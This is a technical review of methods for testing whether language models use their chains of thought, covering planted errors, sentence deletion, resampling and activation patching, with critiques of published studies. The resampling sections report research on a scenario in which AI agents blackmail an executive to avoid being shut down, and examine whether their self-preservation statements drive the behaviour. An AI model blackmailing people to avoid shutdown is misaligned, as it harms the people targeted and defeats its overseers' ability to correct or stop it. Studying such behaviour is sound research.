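
A program can usually check whether an answer is wrong, but distinguishing a silent bypass from a self-correction requires reading the text. Jia and Mu used another language model, Claude Haiku, to do this. They then had a model rejudge the 15,336 Gemma continuations in which the error had not propagated, using four versions of the instructions. The share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording.

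Much of the disagreement concerns continuations that use the right value without comment. In one case, the altered step said that "not(True)" is true, and the model then used the correct value, false. One version of the instructions counts this as an implicit correction, and another counts it as a bypass because the model never mentions the error.

The error propagation rate was the same under all four versions of the instructions because the judge never rescored the continuations already in that category. Better evidence that the category is reliable is that two people who independently labelled 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. Their labels for bypass and self-correction were closest to those produced by the instructions behind the 89.2% figure, so most of the recoveries were probably silent.

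The annotators also found a problem with the headline figure for BIG-Bench Hard. Of 35 continuations that the software had classified as error propagation, 14 had the correct answer. The software had usually mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice. In a small random sample, the annotators found error propagation in 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 11 in the original labels, and in 4 of 27 on MMLU. This reduces the gap between the benchmarks to 9 points, with a standard error of about 11, so the sample is too small to confirm that the gap exists. The 64.5% for multistep arithmetic is more reliable because the answers are whole numbers, which the software compares directly.

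Blank outputs can also be mislabeled. When Jia and Mu planted a sentence asserting a wrong answer in Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K traces, the model stopped without writing anything in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the sentence as its final answer. They counted these blanks as error propagation but left them out of their main comparisons. Readers could decide for themselves how to classify such results if studies separately reported how often the answer changed, how often the model wrote nothing, and how often it mentioned the error.

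### Starting only from correct answers

Jia and Mu kept the 7,691 of their 11,390 questions that Gemma answered correctly with enough reasoning steps. Such a filter is common, because planting an error reveals little when the answer was already wrong. But it affects tasks differently. It removed 14% of the questions from GSM8K and 42% from BIG-Bench Hard, and on a hard task more of the remaining correct answers are likely to be fragile or lucky.

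Each MMLU question has four options, so we can roughly estimate how many correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4. Gemma scored 93% on high-school psychology, which gives k = 0.91, and 38% on abstract algebra, which gives k = 0.17. Lucky guesses would make up about 2.5% of the correct answers in psychology and 54% in algebra.

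If any edit to the trace, even a harmless one, made the model guess again whenever it was guessing before, three quarters of the new guesses would be wrong. This alone would produce wrong answers in about 2% of the psychology cases and 41% of the algebra cases. Jia and Mu report propagation rates of 7.5% for psychology and 49.5% for algebra. Guessing could therefore explain most of the gap between these two subjects, although Jia and Mu regard the differences between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence that models follow their traces more on hard questions.

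This assumption is extreme, and real models don't divide neatly into knowing and guessing. Jia and Mu also have some evidence that the planted errors did more than disturb the model. Words that appeared only in the altered step recurred more often in continuations with wrong answers than in silent bypasses, though on BIG-Bench Hard the rates were only 1.7% and 0.8%. A more direct test would make a harmless edit at the same point in each trace and count how many answers change. If harmless edits changed 20% of the answers on BIG-Bench Hard, the errors themselves would account for only about half of the 40.9%.

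### Measuring confidence instead of answers

A planted error can weaken the model's preference for the right answer without changing which answer it gives. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with a normalised logit difference. They take the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best alternative, and divide this margin by S, a constant that reflects how widely the model's scores usually vary. If LD is the result, their measure is

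NLDD = 100 × (LD with the clean trace − LD with the corrupted trace) / |LD with the clean trace|

Suppose that after the clean trace the right answer scores 20 and the best alternative scores 16, a margin of 4. If the margin falls to 1 after the corrupted trace, the NLDD is 100 × (4 − 1)/4 = 75. A value of 0 means the error had no effect on the margin, and a value above 100 means a wrong answer now scores higher than the right one. If the margin rises to 6, the NLDD is −50, so the error made the model more confident in the right answer.

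Ye and colleagues introduced S to compare models whose scores have different ranges, but S is the same for both traces, so it cancels out of the formula. The numbers are comparable because the formula divides by the clean margin. This division also means that a few questions on which the model was barely confident can dominate an average. For example, if the clean margin is only 0.1 and the corrupted one is −0.9, the NLDD is 1,000.

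Ye and colleagues tested three small open models on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, the average NLDD was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. Jia and Mu found that errors in GSM8K traces changed only 3.9% of the same Gemma model's answers. The results are compatible because Jia and Mu let the model continue, and it nearly always got back to the right answer, whereas Ye and colleagues read the scores without letting it continue.

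PrOntoQA consists of logical deductions about invented creatures ("every wumpus is a zumpus"). The average on it was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and 20.6 for Llama, but −52.5 for Gemma, which got 99% of the questions right. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's trace is a post-hoc rationalisation that distracts it from an answer it has already computed. The negative value shows that the answer didn't rely on the corrupted steps in the expected direction. But changing the trace moved Gemma's scores a good deal, so the value isn't evidence that the trace has no effect.

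Ye and colleagues corrupted different steps to find the one with the largest average effect, which they call the reasoning horizon. They place it 70–85% of the way through the trace and suggest that developers could cut the text after it. Their step-by-step results vary more widely, from 63% to 100%. The largest effect comes at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, step 9 or 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task, and step 11 or 16 of 16 on PrOntoQA. For two of the three models on PrOntoQA, it comes at the last step, so there is no later text to cut.

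The design also combines two changes, since Ye and colleagues corrupt a step and delete all the correct steps that follow it. For example, if the margin is 4 with the full trace, 1.5 when the trace stops after a correct fifth step, and 1 when it stops after a corrupted one, the NLDD is 75. The missing steps account for 62.5 of that and the error for only 12.5. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a small effect could mean either that the step doesn't matter or that the earlier steps were already enough. Comparing two traces that stop at the same point, one with the error and one without, would isolate the error's effect.

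Whether the model can continue reasoning also affects which steps seem important. Jia and Mu found that errors a quarter of the way through the trace propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. An early error can feed into many later steps if the model continues, but when it has to answer immediately, the result is often in the steps closest to the answer.

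### Deleting sentences from a visible answer

Deleting a step avoids the need to invent a plausible error. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models from several developers on up to six tasks. They define two quantities:

- Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer.
- Sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model gets only that sentence along with the question.

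They multiply necessity by (1 − sufficiency) to get a single score. Some of their results, in percent, were:

| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
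| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write "decorative" reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models such as o4-mini use their steps.

The deleted sentences, however, came from the models' visible responses, not their hidden reasoning. After asking each model to think step by step, the researchers split its response into sentences and put those left after the deletion into a new prompt with the original question. OpenAI does not give users o4-mini's hidden reasoning, so for that model they could delete only sentences from its visible explanation. The new prompt also lets a reasoning model reason privately again before it answers. If GPT-5.4 still calls a review negative after losing one sentence of explanation, that shows it can read the review, but not whether it used its hidden reasoning the first time,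 or even whether it used the deleted sentence.

The o4-mini figures are also too extreme to trust. The film-review task has two possible answers, positive and negative, and the review is in the prompt. A coin flip would match the original answer half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. Most likely, many of its replies were empty or unreadable and the software counted them as changed answers. This could happen if the model used up its output token limit on hidden reasoning. The DeepSeek model's 5.7% on GSM8K is similarly suspicious, because the prompt contained the whole problem and a sentence of the model's own working.

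An earlier error in the same study shows how much the results can depend on how the software extracts answers. On a news-classification task, it initially put the necessity of Claude's sentences at 73%. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the extraction, the figure was 3.5%.

Low necessity can also occur when a model does use its written reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of GSM8K problems right when it had to answer directly and 96% with step-by-step reasoning, yet deleting a sentence almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding", meaning that the structure helps but the particular steps don't matter. But if Kimi states a result in one sentence and repeats it in the next, deleting either sentence leaves the result in place. And unless the deleted sentence is the conclusion, the model can still copy its answer from there.

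Such redundancy could explain even the lowest scores, though Basu and Chakraborty argue that it can't. They claim that if a trace contains k separate routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes through a film review. But that bound means k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% is compatible with any number of routes up to 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Deleting sentences in pairs or larger groups would reveal this kind of redundancy.

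### Disrupting the thinking section

Researchers can edit the thinking section of open models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports edits to nine open reasoning models' own traces. The researchers cut a trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and let the model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters, and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

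The models nearly always recovered. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest. Earlier disruptions did more harm than later ones, as in Jia and Mu's results. Even after five wrong steps separated by reasoning, the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

These recovery results seem to contradict the fragility that Basu and Chakraborty report for reasoning models, and both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But von Recum and colleagues disrupted the thinking section itself and let the model continue, whereas Basu and Chakraborty deleted visible sentences and asked for an answer in a new prompt. The recovery results are the better guide to how these models handle a bad step, because there are doubts about how the software in the deletion study read the answers.

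Two features of the design make recovery look easier than it may be in general. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had solved, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the problems were well within the larger models' abilities. They also counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were correct. A model that was right 80% of the time on every problem would count as robust on 94% of them.

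Models often needed extra text to recover. A wrong step made the rest of QwQ-32B's trace 16% longer, and a Wikipedia paragraph made it 167% longer. The disruption changed the reasoning even when the answer stayed the same. A later section discusses what this self-correction implies about whether the model uses its chain of thought.

The models typically recovered by expressing doubt. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, with phrases such as "let me check". This share rose sharply after most disruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after the disruption also helped. When unrelated reasoning was inserted near the start of traces on logic problems, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points.

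Paraphrasing lowered accuracy the most consistently, although it should have been the most harmless change. Another model rewrote the trace up to the cut, which removed many of the expressions of doubt. The tested models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences, and seven of the nine wrote shorter traces. The amount of altered text may also have contributed, because the paraphrase changed everything before the cut while the other changes affected a single step. Either way, a paraphrase is not a neutral control for a reasoning model, although it made little difference to the assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested.

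Models can question correct steps too. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded with "Wait", checked the step, and accepted it. Models may therefore react to unfamiliar text as well as to errors, and might be less likely to catch a mistake written in their own style. The next section covers resampling a step from the model itself, which avoids introducing foreign text.

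## Resampling steps the model could have written itself

A change to a trace is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences, planted errors and sentences copied from another trace are usually off-policy.

A model may ignore an inserted sentence because it is out of place, not because its meaning is irrelevant. Macar and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI agent learns that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe it. The agent's trace noted that only Kyle could start the wipe, using his passcode. The researchers then inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model went on to quote an email about Kyle's keycard, without addressing the inserted sentence. The preceding sentence only reported a fact from an email, so there was little to doubt, and the model's response doesn't show that doubt has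 no influence on its decisions.

Resampling has the model write the replacement itself:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence of interest, let the model write the rest many times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the trace just before that sentence and let the model continue just as many times, so that it writes a new sentence in that place.
3. Discard the continuations from step 2 whose new sentence means the same as the original.
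4. Compare the answers from step 1 with the remaining answers from step 2.

### The importance of a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this procedure to define a sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance = D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

S is the original sentence and T is its replacement. A is the answer when S stays, A′ is the answer after resampling, and T ≉ S means the two sentences differ in meaning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ: D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), summed over the possible answers a. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

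Suppose a trace for the triangle problem contains the sentence "I'll find the third side with Pythagoras' theorem." When the model continues from that sentence, it gives the answer 30 in 90 of 100 continuations. When it continues from just before the sentence, it writes one with the same meaning in 60 of 100 continuations, and 54 of those 60 end with the answer 30. The other 40 start differently, and only 20 of them end with that answer.

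| Continuations | Answer 30 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 90% | 10% |
| Resampled, all | 74% | 26% |
| Resampled, different meaning only | 50% | 50% |

If we group the other answers together, the importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Without step 3, it would be 0.74 × ln(0.74/0.9) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.1) = 0.10, because most of the resampled continuations contain the same idea as the original.

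The divergence is never negative, so it does not show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. It can also be large because probability moved from one wrong answer to another. If an answer appears only after resampling, the divergence is infinite unless the experimenter smooths the counts.

### Plans matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult maths problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, with an average length of 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had the highest importance, while calculations and recalled facts had less. A smaller model based on Llama showed a similar pattern.

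Forcing an immediate answer after each sentence gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. An immediate answer can't reflect a calculation that the model has planned but not yet done. With resampling, the model will usually do the calculation once it has written the plan, so the method attributes much of the effect to the plan.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first settled on 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model began converting the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and eventually led it to the correct answer. The share of correct continuations had been falling since sentence 6 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers did not show this turning point, because the model had not yet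 done the conversion.

Ten problems are a small sample, and choosing problems with uncertain outcomes guarantees some room for sentences to affect the answer. The ranking of sentence types may not hold for problems that a model nearly always solves.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences compared

In *Thought Branches*, the study that also moved hinted traces to unhinted prompts, Macar and colleagues applied resampling to decisions instead of maths. They adapted a scenario from Anthropic in which the agent can stop its own shutdown by threatening to reveal Kyle's affair, and also used a whistleblowing scenario. Into the traces they inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns or suggesting an alternative. The sentences came from four sources:

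- The researchers wrote them by hand.
- They copied them from another model's traces.
- They copied them from the same model's traces in other contexts.
- They had the model generate several candidates at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

The first three kinds mostly had very little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour.

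The researchers also classified the 128 characters after each insertion by whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the sentence without changing course, or changed its plan. The table gives the share of insertions with no effect and, for blackmail, the share that changed the plan. The last column comes from the same test on maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Maths: no effect |
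|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored sentences from its other traces about as often as handwritten ones. Matching the model's style is therefore not enough to make a sentence influence it, and the sentence probably has to fit its context. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences while checking the probability the model assigned to them, but these were still less effective than resampled ones.

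Resampled sentences immediately changed the plan only about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the others, a smaller difference than the "no effect" column suggests. Most of the remaining gap in that column comes from sentences that the model acknowledged and then set aside. The case for resampling rests mainly on the larger changes in the final decision.

On maths problems the order reversed, with the model ignoring resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. "Check the sign" is useful advice in almost any calculation, whereas "I'm not sure" needs something to refer to. Off-policy edits therefore don't always understate a sentence's effect.

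Filtering the candidates also makes the comparison harder to interpret, for two reasons. First, resampled sentences differ from handwritten ones in content as well as origin. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" clearly referred to the preceding idea that someone else might have Kyle's passcode, while the handwritten sentences were more generic. Second, a model that readily expresses doubt at some point may already be close to changing its plan there. Points where no candidate qualifies drop out of the resampled condition but stay in the handwritten one. Comparing all four sources only at points where resampling succeeded would remove this second problem.

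### Why planted text is still useful

Jia and Mu accept that a model would not naturally write their planted errors. They defend the errors as stand-ins for wrong steps that a deployed model receives from elsewhere, such as a faulty tool result, a misleading document, another agent's reasoning or an attacker's insertion. If a currency tool returns the wrong exchange rate, for example, users need to know whether that rate changes the answer. Resampling would be a poor way to find out, because the model might never produce that wrong rate itself.

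This is a good reason to use off-policy edits to test robustness, but not to estimate how the model uses its own reasoning. A planted error that carries through to the answer still shows that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer may only mean that the text looked out of place.

### When a deleted idea comes back

Replacing a sentence once doesn't always remove its idea. If researchers replace the sentence "I could use the affair as leverage", the model may express the same idea three sentences later. The answer will then hardly change, even if it depends on that idea.

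Macar and colleagues therefore keep going. After replacing the sentence, they look for the closest match in the new continuation. If it is similar enough to the original, they go back to that point and resample from there, repeating this until the idea stays away or they reach a maximum number of attempts. The number of rounds an idea survives is its resilience. They then calculate importance from traces in which the idea never returns:

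importance++ = D[p(A′ | no later sentence ≈ S) ‖ p(A)]

Going back each time the idea returns is better than generating complete traces and discarding those that contain it. Suppose that after the replacement the model takes route X in 80% of continuations and route Y in 20%. The idea returns in 90% of continuations on route X and never on route Y. Without the idea, the model blackmails Kyle half the time on route X and never on route Y. Going back keeps the routes' shares at 80% and 20%, so the blackmail rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Discarding whole traces keeps only a tenth of those on route X, which leaves 8 for every 20 on route Y. The blackmail rate would then be 0.5 × 8/28 = 14%, making the idea seem more important than it is. The published method still has a milder version of this problem because it has to exclude traces in which the idea returns after every attempt to remove it.

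### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Traces in the blackmail scenario often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which suggest that the model blackmails Kyle to save itself. Macar and colleagues tested this on four open reasoning models. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each model and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001–0.003, a divergence that corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points for an outcome with a probability near 50%. Sentences that planned the blackmail were more important. All categories had looked about equally important before the researchers accounted for returning ideas. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences, whether resampled or not,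 also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences work more as after-the-fact rationalisations than as causes, but they call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. At least two reasons support that caution. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the agent's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so much the same consideration remains in the prompt after a sentence about survival is deleted. A self-preservation motive could also affect the model's behaviour through the planning sentences without the model ever stating it.

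The contrast with planning sentences is partly due to their content. One of them proposed an email making clear that Kyle's affair would come out. A trace can easily end in a blackmail email without mentioning survival, but it can hardly do so without expressing a plan of this kind.

The numbers are also surprisingly low. If an outcome can go either way, two sets of 100 continuations will differ by chance alone, with an average divergence of about 0.01. Values well below that suggest that the calculation pooled many continuations, or that the outcome was often nearly certain by the time the model wrote these sentences, in which case no sentence at that point could have had much effect.

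### Matching meanings and paying for samples

To test whether two sentences mean the same thing, software converts each into a vector, called an embedding, and measures the angle between the vectors. Bogdan and colleagues counted two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and resampled sentences in their data, so about half of those pairs count as different. Sentences such as "the third side is 13 cm" and "the third side is 14 cm" may also count as equivalent because nearly all their words match, although they lead to different answers.

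When the model nearly always writes the same thing at a step, the filter leaves few continuations to compare. These steps are often the routine ones that a reader would most expect the answer to depend on. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten different replacements remain.

The other main limit is compute. Continuations sampled just after one sentence can also be used as the ones sampled just before the next, so each sentence needs only one set of 100. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Even with this reuse, resampling the whole trace takes 14,400 continuations of about 2,100 tokens each, or about 30 million tokens.

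A test with fewer continuations would miss smaller effects. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) calculate that 50 continuations at each of two neighbouring points give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 28 percentage points. Detecting a change of 10 points takes about 392 at each point. They reduced the number needed by assuming that the chance of reaching a given answer stays constant for stretches of the trace and then jumps, which let them pool all the continuations within a stretch.

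Another option is to pool similar sentences across traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by as much as 7.5 points for one résumé. For another, sentences mentioning that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

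### Can a reader spot the steps that matter?

This sampling would be unnecessary if the important steps were obvious from the text. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can identify them, but did not test human readers.

One measure of a step's importance is its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. The advantage is the probability that the model reaches its original answer after the step, minus the probability just before it. In one geometry problem, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and proposed looking for an error. The first had no effect, but the second led to a sign error in a point's position and raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

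A step counted as consequential if the researchers could be at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps qualified in the main set of maths traces, which came from Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. The judges saw the problem, the correct answer, the full response and the step in question. They were scored on how well they ranked consequential steps above others, using the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing scores about 0.02. Because the labels are noisy estimates, even a perfect judge could score only about 0.5–0.6.

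Qwen3.6-27B, the best judge without special training, scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Models trained for the task scored 0.28–0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065–0.10 on those that ended in a right one. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong responses are easier partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might score higher, although larger trained models did little better than smaller ones.

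Part of the gap comes from the definition of importance. Advantage depends on how likely the model was to take the step anyway, which the text doesn't show. In the triangle example, the sentence about Pythagoras' theorem has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. Compared only with different sentences, it makes a difference of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Du and colleagues prove the general relation:

difference from the alternatives = advantage / (1 − probability of the same step)

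Here the difference is 0.16/(1 − 0.6) = 0.40. If the model wrote the sentence 99% of the time, the same difference would give an advantage of only 0.004. Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. A reader who calls such a step important may therefore be right about its role in the argument, and mistaken only in thinking that the model's chance of success changed there.

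The same point limits another of their conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But each continuation from the first step includes a whole new trace, so a high success rate shows that the model reliably reaches the answer by reasoning, not that it had the answer before it started.

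They also gave the model 100 moral dilemmas with and without a remark about what an expert thought. Responses contained a consequential step 15% of the time with the remark and 58% without it. The remark stays in the prompt for every continuation, so the model can reach the expert's view from almost any point. This is compatible with the gradual influence of hinted traces in the transplant experiment, where the researchers removed the hint before the model continued.

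### A cheaper approximation

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that generates no new text. It splits the question and the response into units, such as sentences. It deletes one unit at a time, runs the model once over the remaining text, and records the probability the model assigns to each later unit. A linear regression then scores each unit's influence on every later unit.

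For example, suppose the tokens in "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" have an average log probability of −0.1 in the full trace and −0.9 after the line that calculates 13 is deleted. With one deletion at a time and no extra penalty in the regression, that line's score is the drop, 0.8. A 144-sentence trace with a six-sentence question would take about 150 passes through the model, instead of 14,400 continuations.

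Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five sets of problems. They deleted the highest-scoring units and measured how much this lowered the probability of the later text. AttriCoT nearly always beat a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks the model's attention to one sentence at a time. On GSM8K, its lead over the stronger version of that method ranged from 3% to 19%. The older method was slightly better for one model on a set of logic puzzles. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it measures nearly the same thing AttriCoT uses to calculate its scores.

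The study did not compare AttriCoT with resampling, but the two will probably disagree. AttriCoT keeps the later text fixed, so deleting sentence 13 in the binary-digits problem would leave the finished decimal conversion in the trace, and the answer might remain just as probable. Resampling counts the sentence as a turning point because the model might never have done the conversion without it. AttriCoT takes less compute partly because it does not stay on-policy, so deleting a sentence can leave text that the model would not have written.

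Like the single-sentence deletions in the previous section, AttriCoT misses redundancy. Wei and colleagues list the linear model and the single deletions among their method's limitations. Adding deletions of two units at once improved the results only slightly.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, 2026) account for redundancy by testing each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in a step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. Each time, they measure how much changing the step alters the probability of the original answer, and they average the sizes of the two effects. Suppose a trace calculates the triangle's perimeter and then checks it. Changing only the check leaves the probability of the answer 30 at 0.95. When the earlier steps are changed, the probability is 0.60 with the original check and 0.10 with the changed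 one. The score is (0 + 0.50)/2 = 0.25, whereas the first test alone would give zero.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, only 2.3% of steps in the traces of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that few steps drive the answer. But a step that matters only as a backup scores zero on the first test, so its average across the two tests can't exceed 0.5. The 2.3% therefore excludes all such steps, which the second test was designed to find.

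## How activation patching works on a chain of thought

Activation patching changes the vectors inside the network, whereas all the tests so far change the words of the question or the trace. The experimenter saves activations from one run, the donor, and writes them over the corresponding activations in another run, the recipient. If the output moves towards the donor's answer, the copied activations probably carried information that affects the answer.

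### The procedure

The triangle example suits patching because its two versions line up token by token. When the legs are 5 cm and 12 cm, the trace reads √(25 + 144) = 13, then 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. When they are 9 cm and 12 cm, it reads √(81 + 144) = 15, then 9 + 12 + 15 = 36. The first question is the original, and the second is the changed one.

The steps follow the outline that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give in *How to use and interpret activation patching*:

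1. Choose two texts that differ in one fact and lead to different answers.
2. Run the model on the donor text and save its activations.
3. Choose a layer, one or more token positions, and the kind of activation to copy.
4. Run the model on the recipient text, and overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the scores of the two answers.
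6. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Both texts should stop just before the total, after "5 + 12 + 13 =" and "9 + 12 + 15 =", because the model could otherwise copy the total from the trace. Some models split numbers into single digits, so 30 and 36 start with the same token. In that case, the experimenter has to supply the 3 and compare the model's scores for 0 and 6 as the next digit.

The simplest patch copies the whole hidden state at one position and layer. A finer patch copies only what one attention head or one MLP adds to that state. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole hidden states and moving to finer patches later. Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once, but Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that this typically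 gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, and they suggest trying single layers first.

A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two runs. Changing a leg from 5 to 9 can help locate where the model keeps the length of the third side, but it can't locate the decision to use Pythagoras' theorem, which is the same in both runs. A donor question about the triangle's area would be better for locating that decision.

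### Restoring an answer and disrupting one

Patching can go in either direction. In "denoising", the experimenter copies activations from the original run into the changed one to restore the answer 30. In "noising", they copy activations from the changed run into the original one to disrupt that answer.

If copying in the original activations restores the answer, those activations were sufficient to bring it back while everything else stayed changed. If replacing the original activations disrupts the answer, they were necessary to keep it while everything else stayed intact. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

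Suppose the model adds the three sides, reading the first leg from one position and the third side from another. Restoring only the third side gives 9 + 12 + 13 = 34, and restoring only the leg gives 5 + 12 + 15 = 32. Neither patch restores the answer of 30, although disrupting either value is enough to change it. Now suppose the trace states the third side twice and the model needs only one of the statements. Disrupting one has no effect because the other is intact. Disruption therefore finds parts that the model needs together, while restoration is better at finding parts that can replace one another.

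Restoring also tends to favour late layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a neuron in its second layer that combines the two words. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects both words. In the extreme case, copying the last position's hidden state after the final layer always restores the answer completely, because the model calculates its scores from that vector. The experimenter therefore learns nothing about how the model reached the answer.

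### Measuring recovery

Let LD be the score for 30 minus the score for 36. Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect of a restoring patch as

recovery = (LD patched − LD changed) / (LD original − LD changed)

Suppose LD is 6 in the original run, −4 in the changed run, and 1 after the patch. Recovery is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap. For a disrupting patch, the equivalent measure is the drop in LD divided by the same gap. If the patch lowers LD in the original run from 6 to 3, the disruption is (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3. Both measures can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

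A patch can do well on this measure just by damaging the model. Suppose that in the changed run the answer 30 has a score of 14 and the answer 36 has a score of 18, and a patch lowers both scores to 5. LD rises from −4 to 0, which counts as 40% recovery even though the score for 30 has fallen. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking each answer's score separately, though they generally trust the logit difference most.

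A different weakness of probabilities is that they can barely fall when they are already close to zero. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". In their changed prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. As a result, they missed an attention head that works against the right answer when they measured probability, but detected it when they measured the logit difference.

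### Patching as mediation analysis

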